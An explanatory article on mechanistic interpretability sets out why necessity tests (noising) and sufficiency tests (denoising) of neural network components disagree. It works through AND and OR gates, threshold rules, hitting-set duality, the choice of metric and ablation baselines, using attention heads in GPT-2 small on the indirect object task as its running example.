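# Why tests of necessity and sufficiency disagree about neural network components: AND gates and OR gates

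## Components, patching and the two tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Researchers often change the activity of one part while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. One standard test removes a part's normal contribution to find out whether the network needs it for a given behaviour. Another starts from a run in which the behaviour is absent and restores only that part's contribution, to find out whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A part often passes one test and fails the other, so the tests do not simply separate important parts from unimportant ones.

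The best-known case concerns three attention heads (units that copy information from one word's position to another) in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers call them L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, after their layer and their place in it, counting from zero. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ranks every head by how much of the correct behaviour returns when its normal output is restored, and these three rank highest on sentences that should end in a particular person's name. But when Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) disabled all three at once in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Later work also found small effects. In *MURANO*, by Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), the preference rose slightly after the heads were disabled, from 3.484 to 3.520. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), disabling them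 reduced a preference of 2.57 by 0.28. Neither kind of experiment is mistaken, even though the heads look essential when their output is restored and close to dispensable when they are disabled.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This running record is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after any layer as a plain sum:

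stream = token embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

The embedding is the initial list of numbers for each token. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can copy an earlier name to the position of the last word. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each, 144 heads in all. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

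A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour.

Each component adds its output to the stream, and later components take the result as input. Changing one head in layer 9 therefore changes the input to every head and MLP after it, and may change their outputs. Because an intervention on one component seldom affects only that component, removing it usually does not measure its separate contribution.

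### The indirect object task and the logit difference

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task that has since become a standard test case. In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The rule is to choose whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They generated sentences of this kind from fifteen templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

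They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here Mary minus John. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. It gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The figures of 3.484 and 2.57 above are on the same kind of scale.

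The logit difference isolates the choice between Mary and John. A component that raises the score of every name equally, perhaps because it detects that some name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that the measure suits the architecture, because what a component writes to the residual stream has an almost linear effect on the logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends heavily on the probability's starting value.

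### Activation patching

The main tool for both tests is activation patching: overwriting part of a network's activity in one run with activity saved from another. It needs two prompts that match as closely as possible except in the detail under study. For the IOI task a suitable pair is:

- Clean prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

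The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is positive.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the outputs again. The logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John, is now negative.
3. Run the model a third time on one of the two prompts. When the computation reaches the chosen component, replace its output with the value saved from the other prompt. Let everything later in the network compute as usual from the altered stream.
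4. Compare the logit difference in this patched run with the first two.

A researcher can repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the 144 heads and obtain a map of which ones matter. To put the results on a common scale, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs. When the third run uses the corrupted prompt, this gives:

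recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean run scores 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0. The recovery is then 3.5 / 7, or one half. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the behaviour, and 0 means it had no effect.

The matched prompt lets patching target components with a specific role. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that respond to the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that respond to the language. Patching will not find a component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the model relies on it.

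Researchers also remove components by cruder methods, called ablation. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, so it may not have a neutral effect on the rest of the network. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across those prompts but keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on a corrupted prompt, so it is a form of activation patching.

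The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are used for the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the ablation would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every sentence in the set.

### Noising and denoising

Step 3 leaves open which prompt the third run uses, and the two options make the two tests.

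In noising, the third run uses the clean prompt and replaces only the chosen component's output with its corrupted value. If the model stops preferring Mary, the rest of the network could not make up for the loss, so the component was necessary. If the model still answers Mary, the component's clean output was not necessary, though the component may still have contributed to the answer before the patch.

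In denoising, the third run uses the corrupted prompt but sets the component to its clean value, so the activity in the rest of the model still favors John. If the preference for Mary returns, the component's clean output was sufficient to restore it. If nothing changes, the component may be irrelevant, or it may have an effect only in combination with others that are still corrupted.

Written as differences in score, the two effects are:

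noising effect = clean run − clean run with the component corrupted

denoising effect = corrupted run with the component clean − corrupted run

The two lines have no run in common. The first gives the component's effect when the rest of the network starts out right, and the second gives its effect when the rest starts out wrong. The results must match if the component adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other components. Without such a condition, a large value on one line does not limit the value on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the two directions are not mirror images and that neither result implies the other.

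*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formalises this by comparing patching with ablation of a network's weights in an idealised model. In this model, success in patching depends on how much contrast a component supplies between the two inputs, while success in ablation depends on how much it contributes on the input under test. The paper proves that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

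The two tests also disagree in trained networks. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a transformer in which restoring clean inputs to the second attention layer returned one sub-task, copy-last, to its normal accuracy, so the layer is sufficient by the denoising test. But the model does not need that layer for the task, because the first attention layer has already written the answer into the residual stream, where a later MLP layer can read it. The evidence from TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, is less clear-cut. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports attention heads for which both tests peak around layers 12 and 13, but also a case in which the most necessary layer differs from the most restorable one.

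A toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows the opposite case, a component that is necessary but not sufficient. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head leaves the neuron with "Peace" but not "Nobel", so the completion fails, which shows that the head is necessary. Denoising only the head gives the neuron "Nobel" and a random word, so the completion fails again, which shows that the head is not sufficient.

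A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore go wrong in a predictable way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mistake in which researchers successfully patch a set of components and then claim that this set is *the* mechanism, although other routes through the network might have worked equally well. The paper recommends running both tests. However, most methods for finding circuits automatically rely on noising, according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

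### Two senses of "sufficient"

Researchers in this field use "sufficient" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the denoising test, a researcher restores one component in a corrupted run and lets everything after it recompute. In the other test, here called isolation, a researcher runs a component or a whole circuit while holding all the other components at corrupted or average values. Barez and colleagues use both definitions in one survey, isolation for circuits and denoising for single components. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, also uses both tests. Its sufficiency test sets all but a few chosen components to zero, and its patching experiments restore single pieces of a corrupted run.

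In the Nobel example, the two give opposite results. Denoising the second-layer neuron restores "Prize", because the neuron's saved value already reflects the clean output of the head before it. Heimersheim and Nanda regard it as a crucial point about denoising that a restored component carries the results of everything upstream. When the same neuron is run in isolation, with the head held at its corrupted value, the test fails because the neuron has to recompute its output without receiving "Nobel".

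For early components, the tests can disagree in the other direction, with denoising succeeding where isolation fails. When researchers restore an early component in a corrupted run, later components may pass its signal on to the output. If they hold those later components fixed, the signal can reach the logits only directly. Isolation therefore requires the whole chain from input to output, while denoising can succeed with a cross-section of the chain at one depth. In the argument about gates, researchers who call a single component individually sufficient mean it in the denoising sense.

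The result of a necessity test also depends on whether the rest of the network can respond, which explains part of the puzzle in GPT-2 small. Bayat Makou and colleagues also noised the heads one at a time while freezing all the others at their clean values. In this test, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 caused the three largest drops in logit difference of any heads in the model. The ablation that left the score at 3.520 removed all three together but let later heads react. The usual explanation is that some of those later heads act as backups.

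Freezing cannot explain, however, why noising and denoising disagree when both let the later network recompute. The toy example involves no freezing, yet patching its first-layer head changes the answer when the surrounding activity is clean but not when it is corrupted. The standard explanation is that a component's effect depends on the state of the others because of how they combine. A behaviour may need every component in a group, as an AND gate needs all its inputs to be on, or any one of them, as an OR gate does.

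## Why AND and OR gates make the two tests disagree

Suppose, for simplicity, that a behaviour is either present or absent, and that n components carry the whole difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose also that none of these components feeds into another, so a researcher can give each one its clean or corrupted output independently of the rest. Let N be the set of all n components and S the set of those given their clean output. The function f(S) equals 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The behaviour is present when every component is clean, so f(N) = 1, and absent when none is, so f(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set.

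In this notation, the two tests of a component i are:

i is individually necessary if f(N without i) = 0

i is individually sufficient if f({i}) = 1

Scores in real models change by degrees, but ones and zeros are enough to derive the disagreement.

### Truth tables for two components

Two components, A and B, have only four possible states:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |
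| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and corrupts one component, while denoising starts in the bottom row and cleans one, so both lead to a middle row. Noising A and denoising B produce the same state, with A corrupted and B clean. If the behaviour is absent in that state, A is necessary and B is not sufficient. If it is present, B is sufficient and A is not necessary.

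An AND gate outputs 0 when only one of A and B is on, so each input is necessary but neither is sufficient. An OR gate outputs 1 in those cases, so each input is sufficient but neither is necessary.

This account of patching comes from Heimersheim and Nanda, who include a third component, C, that computes the gate and connects to the output. C passes both tests whichever gate it computes. Noising therefore finds all three components of an AND circuit but only C in an OR circuit, and denoising finds all three components of an OR circuit but only C in an AND circuit. (Their paragraph on the OR gate prints "denoising" in two places where the argument requires "noising".)

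Chen and colleagues extend the result to gates with any number of inputs. They conclude that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse. Both methods recover ADDER gates, the paper's term for gates in which each component adds its own share to the output.

### At least k of n

Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, write both gates as thresholds. If a clean component counts as 1 and a corrupted one as 0, A OR B means the sum is at least 1, and A AND B means it is at least 2. Both are cases of a more general rule that the behaviour appears when at least k of the n components are clean.

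Under this rule, denoising a single component leaves exactly one clean, which is enough only if k = 1. Noising a single component leaves n − 1 clean, which is too few only if k = n. For three components, the results are:

| Rule | Individually sufficient? | Individually necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 3 (OR) | yes | no |
| at least 2 of 3 | no | no |
| at least 3 of 3 (AND) | no | yes |

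The middle row is a majority vote. A researcher who noises and then denoises each component individually gets six null results, although these three components completely determine the behaviour. For larger n, OR and AND are still the two extreme thresholds, and neither test detects any component at any threshold between them.

### Only a single bottleneck passes both tests

The disagreement follows from monotonicity alone and does not depend on thresholds. Monotonicity means that making more components clean never removes the behaviour, so if S is a subset of T, then f(S) ≤ f(T). AND, OR and every "at least k of n" rule satisfy this condition.

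If f is monotone, component i is individually sufficient, and component j is individually necessary, then i and j are the same component.

1. Because i is sufficient, f({i}) = 1. Because j is necessary, f(N without j) = 0.
2. If i and j were different, i would be one of the components left after removing j, so {i} would lie inside N without j.
3. Monotonicity would then give f({i}) ≤ f(N without j), that is, 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible.

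If a component passes both tests, it alone decides the behaviour. Any set that contains it has f = 1, because the component is sufficient and adding others never lowers f. Any set that lacks it has f = 0, because removing the component from N already gives f = 0 and removing others never raises f. All the other components therefore fail both tests.

Without such a bottleneck, all the components that pass a test must pass the same one. In A OR (B AND C), only A is sufficient and no component is necessary. In A AND (B OR C), only A is necessary and no component is sufficient. Researchers should therefore expect the tests to disagree whenever more than one component matters.

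The proof applies to components at one cross-section of the network, or to experiments that fix the output of every component under study. The "Nobel Peace Prize" example meets neither condition, so it does not contradict the proof, even though its second-layer neuron is sufficient and its first-layer head is necessary. The head feeds the neuron, so noising the head also changes the neuron's output, and the head is no longer the only component that differs from the clean run. If the researcher held the neuron at its clean value while noising the head, the model would still answer "Prize".

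### Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts

In the indirect object task, the choice of clean prompt is arbitrary, because a researcher could just as well choose to explain the answer "John".

Suppose that the preference for Mary is an AND of two heads, so that it needs the Mary-sentence output of both. Then a John-sentence output in either head is enough to remove it. If the model prefers John whenever it does not prefer Mary, the preference for John is an OR of the same two heads. This is De Morgan's law from elementary logic:

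NOT (A AND B) = (NOT A) OR (NOT B)

In general, the swap replaces f by a dual function g. If S is now the set of components that carry their values from the John sentence, then:

g(S) = 1 − f(N without S)

Swapping the clean and corrupted labels turns a noising experiment into a denoising one, so necessary components become sufficient and vice versa. A rule of "at least k of n" becomes "at least n − k + 1 of n". The majority rule for three components stays the same, which is why it fails both tests equally. The swap doesn't change the network, so calling two heads an AND gate is incomplete without saying which prompt counts as clean.

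### Sufficient sets and blocking sets

Single-component tests examine at most 2n of the 2ⁿ possible states. Patching several components together gives access to the rest. A set S is sufficient if f(S) = 1, and a set B is a blocking set if corrupting all of it destroys the behaviour, so that f(N without B) = 0. A set of either kind is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also of that kind. For A AND B, the only minimal sufficient set is {A, B}, and the minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B}. For A OR B, the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}, and the only minimal blocking set is {A, B}.

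The two kinds of set determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. If f is monotone, a set is sufficient exactly when it hits every blocking set:

- If S misses some blocking set B, then S lies inside N without B, where the behaviour is absent. By monotonicity it is absent for S too, so S is not sufficient.
- If S is not sufficient, then corrupting everything outside S destroys the behaviour. The components outside S therefore form a blocking set, and S misses it.

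The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that a set is blocking exactly when it hits every sufficient set.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved a version of this duality for circuits, which applies to the smallest sets, meaning those with the fewest members. A smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and a smallest hitting set for all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set. A minimal set is not always a smallest one. In A OR (B AND C), both {A} and {B, C} are minimal sufficient sets, but only {A} has the fewest members.

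The version for minimal sets goes back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues applied it to machine learning in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), studying a classifier's input features rather than its internal components. They showed that the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sets whose change can overturn it, and vice versa.

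### A worked example with four components

Suppose that the behaviour has two separate routes, each of which needs two components:

f = (A AND B) OR (C AND D)

Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. Noising A alone does nothing either, because C and D still produce the behaviour. By symmetry, all four components fail both tests. The six pairs give more information:

| Pair | Denoise only this pair | Noise only this pair |
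|---|---|---|
| A, B | behaviour returns | behaviour survives |
| C, D | behaviour returns | behaviour survives |
| A, C | no effect | behaviour breaks |
| A, D | no effect | behaviour breaks |
| B, C | no effect | behaviour breaks |
| B, D | no effect | behaviour breaks |

Every pair of components passes exactly one of the two tests. The minimal sufficient sets are the two routes, {A, B} and {C, D}. A blocking set has to interrupt both routes, so the minimal blocking sets contain one component from each: {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}.

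A researcher who knew only these four blocking sets could work out the routes. {A, B} hits all four because each contains either A or B, and {C, D} hits all four for the same reason. Any other set that hits all four must contain one of these pairs. A set that contains neither pair lacks at least one component from each, so it misses the blocking set made of those two components. The researcher could also work out the blocking sets from the routes, because a set that hits both routes must contain a component from each, and there are four ways to choose one from each.

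The damage from removing a pair can also show which gate joins its members. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) define the interaction between two components as the damage from removing both minus the damage from removing each one separately. For a two-component OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For an AND gate, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because either removal already does all the damage. In simulations of a fly's nervous system, the dominant pair in a walking circuit of 148 neurons had an interaction of −0.89, close to the value for an AND gate. The circuit also contained three individually necessary interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons).

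### The disagreement disappears for sets

In the four-component example, every component belongs to both a minimal sufficient set and a minimal blocking set. More generally, if f is monotone, a component belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal blocking set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states this result for the features of a classifier, as a consequence of the hitting-set duality, and the proof for components is short.

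1. Let i belong to a minimal sufficient set S. Because S is minimal, the behaviour is absent when only the other members of S are clean.
2. It follows that i and all the components outside S together form a blocking set. Choose a minimal blocking set B inside it.
3. B must share a member with S, because every blocking set hits every sufficient set. The only member of S available is i, so i belongs to B.

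The same argument with the two kinds of set exchanged proves the converse. A researcher who found every minimal set would therefore get the same list of relevant components from noising as from denoising.

The single-component tests disagree because they require more than membership in at least one minimal set. A component is individually necessary exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, and individually sufficient exactly when it belongs to every minimal blocking set. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) draws the same distinction for input features. It calls a feature relevant if it appears in some minimal sufficient set and necessary if it appears in all of them.

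Their example is a decision tree that recommends films. It accepts a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85, and the minimal sufficient sets for this decision are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}. Duration is necessary, while rating and year are only relevant. By the duality, the minimal blocking sets are {duration} and {rating, year}. Changing one feature at a time would find only duration, even though the tree also uses rating and year for this film. Finding those two requires changing them together.

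### What fails without monotonicity

Monotonicity is a real restriction, because a clean component can push against the behaviour. The standard example is XOR (exclusive or), which for two inputs is true when exactly one of them is true, and for longer lists is true when an odd number are. Suppose that the behaviour appears when an odd number of three components are clean:

| Number of clean components | Behaviour |
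|---|---|
| 0 | absent |
| 1 | present |
| 2 | absent |
| 3 | present |

Denoising any one component restores the behaviour, and noising any one destroys it. All three components pass both tests, so passing both no longer identifies a single bottleneck. The proof fails at its last step because denoising a second component removes the behaviour, so f({i}) can be 1 while f of a larger set is 0.

The hitting-set rule also fails. Hadad and colleagues construct a network that outputs the XOR of its six components. One component passes on the input x₂, two pass on x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network's output is always x₂. The first component alone gives the same output, so it is sufficient. But removing one copy of x₁ leaves the other uncancelled, which makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1. The removed copy is therefore necessary for the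 full network, but the sufficient set containing only the first component does not include it.

Ordinary arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Another of their examples has three hidden units. For an input x between 0 and 1, all three units have the value x, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third. When x = 1, the full network's output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Removing either the first or the third unit alone changes the output to 0, and removing the second alone changes it to 2. Removing the first two together leaves it at 1. An algorithm that deletes one unit at a time would stop immediately and return the whole network as the circuit, although the third unit by itself gives the same output.

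A stricter definition of sufficiency can restore monotonicity. In work on explaining classifiers, a set of features is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* points out that this definition is monotone for every classifier, because fixing more features only reduces the number of cases in which the prediction could change. Under this definition, one clean component of the three-component XOR is no longer sufficient, since cleaning a second would remove the behaviour. Only all three together are sufficient, and corrupting any one of them breaks the behaviour, so the XOR gives the same test results as an AND gate.

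Hadad and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. They require a circuit to match the full model over a range of inputs and over a range of values for every component outside it. If the range of outside values covers the inputs and allows every mixture of activations, the requirement is monotone. The search is much slower, however. For a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, guaranteeing only that a circuit would still match the model when the outside values changed took about 5,400 seconds per circuit. A search that set the outside values to zero took about 0.1 seconds, but fewer than half of the circuits it found met the stricter standard.

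### Why researchers cannot simply test every set

Noising the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 experiments. Testing every pair would take 10,296, every triple 487,344, and every possible set about 2 × 10⁴³. Chen and colleagues note that repeated tests on combinations could in theory uncover a complete OR gate, but that this turns circuit discovery into an NP problem. No known method solves the hardest problems in that class quickly in every case.

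Finding one minimal sufficient set is much easier if f is monotone. The search starts with every component clean and corrupts them one at a time, leaving each one corrupted if the behaviour survives and restoring it otherwise. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass is enough, so the search needs only one test per component. In the four-component example, testing in the order A, B, C, D leaves A and B corrupted and returns {C, D}, while the reverse order returns {A, B}. Both are minimal sufficient sets, but each omits half of the components that support the behaviour.

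Finding all the minimal sets is harder because there may be so many of them. If a behaviour needs any 10 of 20 components, it has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that even for a simple decision tree, counting the minimal sufficient sets that contain a given feature is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, though modern solvers can often do it in practice. For circuits with feedback loops, such as those in a brain, Sharma and Srivastava prove a stronger result: finding the individually necessary neurons is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their proof relies on the loops, which make even predicting whether the output neuron will ever fire PSPACE-hard. It therefore doesn't apply to a single pass through a transformer, where information moves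 only forward through the layers.

Researchers can still get partial answers. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of at most three components in an image classifier with 31 neurons. The smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set they found gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the one-component-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that size, so no smaller faithful circuit existed. Testing random pairs is less promising. Mahdavi and colleagues sampled 24 random pairs of neurons in the fly walking circuit, and all 24 had an interaction of exactly zero.

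## How graded effects, metrics and prompts decide which gate appears

A truth table records a behaviour as present or absent, but a model's preference for an answer varies by degree, and a single head may supply a tenth of it or nearly all of it. With graded scores, the tests of necessity and sufficiency each return a number instead of a yes or no. The difference between the two numbers measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the other components.

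### The gap between the two tests

Let f be any numerical score, and let f(10) be the score with A clean and B corrupted. The other three states follow the same pattern. For component A, the tests give:

noising effect = f(11) − f(01)

denoising effect = f(10) − f(00)

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect leaves the interaction between A and B:

interaction = f(11) − f(01) − f(10) + f(00)

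Swapping A and B does not change this expression, so B's two tests differ by the same amount. An AND gate gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR gate gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If each component adds a fixed amount whatever the other does, the result is zero. A pair is AND-like when the interaction is positive, OR-like when it is negative, and additive when it is zero.

Many papers, including the study of the fly's walking circuit, calculate the interaction from the damage that removals do. This gives the same number with the opposite sign, which is why the AND-like pair in that study scored −0.89.

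The label "redundant" can also mislead, because some papers use it for components that are AND-like. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. Removing two of its heads together lowered the logit difference by 0.732, although the drops from removing each one alone added up to 2.244. The paper calls such a pair redundant because the two effects overlap. Parts that are redundant in the OR-gate sense show the opposite pattern, in which removing either one has little effect and removing both has a large effect. By the formula above, the jet heads have an interaction of +1.512, so they are AND-like. They go beyond an AND gate, since removing at least one of them alone must do more damage than removing both. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical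 language models, also uses "redundancy" for a joint effect that is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, by 1.806 in its one clear case. By contrast, the eleven heads that *Conditional Co-Ablation* treats as one redundant group in GPT-2 small are OR-like, because removing them together has an effect of 1.30 while their separate effects add up to only 0.67.

In a full network, A has many partners. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the identity still holds if B stands for every route around A. A component's noising effect then equals its denoising effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. They measured these quantities in logit difference for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, over 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task. L9H9, one of the name mover heads that copy the right name to the output, had a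 denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294. It ranked first by denoising and twelfth by noising. L5H5, an earlier head that helps to detect the repeated name, had a denoising effect of just 0.020 but ranked second by noising.

A component can have zero interaction with the rest of the model without being additive. In a majority vote of three, A fails both tests, so its two effects are equal and its interaction with the rest is zero. But A and B form an OR gate while C is clean, because one more vote is enough, and an AND gate while C is corrupted, because both votes are needed. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that one signed number per pair cannot describe how components cooperate. They tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small and recorded the strongest AND-like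 and the strongest OR-like interaction that each pair showed in any context. For pairs of name movers, the AND-like interactions averaged 0.272 and the OR-like ones 0.165. The averages were 0.383 and 0.003 for pairs of an induction head (L5H5's type) and an S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name. This second kind of pair is AND-like almost regardless of context. The name-mover figures suggest that the gate can change with the state of other heads, although an average over three pairs does not show that every pair changes.

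Measuring how a pair of components interacts requires testing all four states, including those that patching a single component never produces. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ran the missing combinations for an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect on the logit difference by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the two outputs contributed almost additively to the logits. However, the experiment held the name mover's output fixed, and the S-inhibition head normally works by changing that output, so the result does not show that the name mover could work without the S-inhibition head.

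### The same two heads under four metrics

Even with all four states measured, which gate appears depends on the score. Suppose that the right answer's margin over the wrong one is −b when two heads are both removed, and that each head adds 2 to the margin when present.

With b = 1, the margin is 3 with both heads, 1 with one and −1 with neither. If the model answers correctly when the margin is positive, either head is enough, so the pair is an OR gate. With b = 3, the margins are 1, −1 and −3, and the model needs both heads, so the pair is an AND gate. In both cases, each head adds 2 logits to the margin whether or not the other is present, so the interaction in logits is zero.

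We can now score the model by the probability of the right answer. If only two answers are possible, this probability is 1 / (1 + e^−margin), which gives 95.3% for a margin of 3, 73.1% for 1, 26.9% for −1 and 4.7% for −3. With b = 1, the probability ranges from 26.9% to 95.3%, a span of 68.4 percentage points. Removing one head lowers it by 22.2 points, about 32% of that span, while restoring one raises it by 46.2 points, about 68%. With b = 3, the two effects swap sizes.

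The table also includes the logarithm of the probability, another common score. Each entry is a share of the difference between the score with neither head and the score with both.

| Score | b = 1, remove one | b = 1, restore one | b = 3, remove one | b = 3, restore one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Probability | 32% | 68% | 68% | 32% |
| Log probability | 21% | 79% | 37% | 63% |
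| Logit difference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At b = 3, the same two heads form an AND gate when measured by accuracy, an AND-like pair by probability, an OR-like pair by log probability and an additive pair by logit difference.

The shape of each curve explains the pattern. Probability rises slowly at low margins, quickly around zero and slowly again at high margins. With b = 1, removing a head moves the margin along the flat upper part of the curve, while restoring one moves it across the steep middle. Log probability keeps flattening as the margin rises, so additive heads always look OR-like on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general rule in which the interaction is the product of how far A's output changes, how far the rest of the model changes, and how sharply the score curves between the four states. A linear score therefore adds no interaction of its own.

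Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because of this curvature, which means the same 2-logit change can shift probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is riskier still when many components each contribute a little, because the whole effect may appear to come from whichever one happens to push the model over the threshold. Accuracy is still the right metric for finding out whether removing a head will change the answer. But an AND gate in accuracy may reflect only the rule that the model outputs the token with the highest logit, not how the heads work together.

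By contrast, a threshold inside the network can create an AND gate even when the metric is logit difference. Suppose the two heads feed a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. With b = 3, the neuron outputs 1 when both heads are present and 0 otherwise. If its output feeds the right answer's logit, the pair is an AND gate by logit difference. L9H9's interaction of −2.281 also cannot come from the curve that turns logits into probabilities, because the researchers measured it before that step.

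### The value that replaces a component

In the margin example, removing a head set its contribution to zero. Suppose the researcher instead replaces the head's output with its output on a prompt that favors the other name, where it contributes −2. With b = 1, replacing one head lowers the margin from 3 to −1, and replacing both lowers it to −5. The model now needs both heads to answer correctly, so the OR gate appears as an AND gate when measured by accuracy, although the model hasn't changed. If the replacement is instead an average contribution of 1, the margin is still 1 after both heads are replaced, so accuracy stays the same and neither head appears to matter.

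*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation also removes a head's average output, which mean ablation leaves in place. In the extreme case, a head always contributes 5, so setting it to zero removes that 5, while mean ablation and patching between prompts have no effect. If a researcher tests necessity with zero ablation and sufficiency with patching, the head appears necessary but not sufficient, like an input to an AND gate, only because the two tests used different methods.

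How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters varies by model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods across a set of grammatical tasks. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five families of models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five families have average activations close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly identical, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. This is a problem for the study of gates because many of its standard examples come from GPT-2. Bair, Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models with a high correlation, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). They disabled the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and performance fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation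 and 36.3 with mean ablation. Even in GPT-2 small, the largest effects can remain the largest when the replacement changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the MLP in layer 0 ranked first for recalling facts whether the replacement was zero, an average or the activation from another prompt.

### Activations outside the normal range

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component can do harm. Deletion removes information that the model needed, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts information that is wrong, or that conflicts with the rest of the network in a way that never occurred in training.

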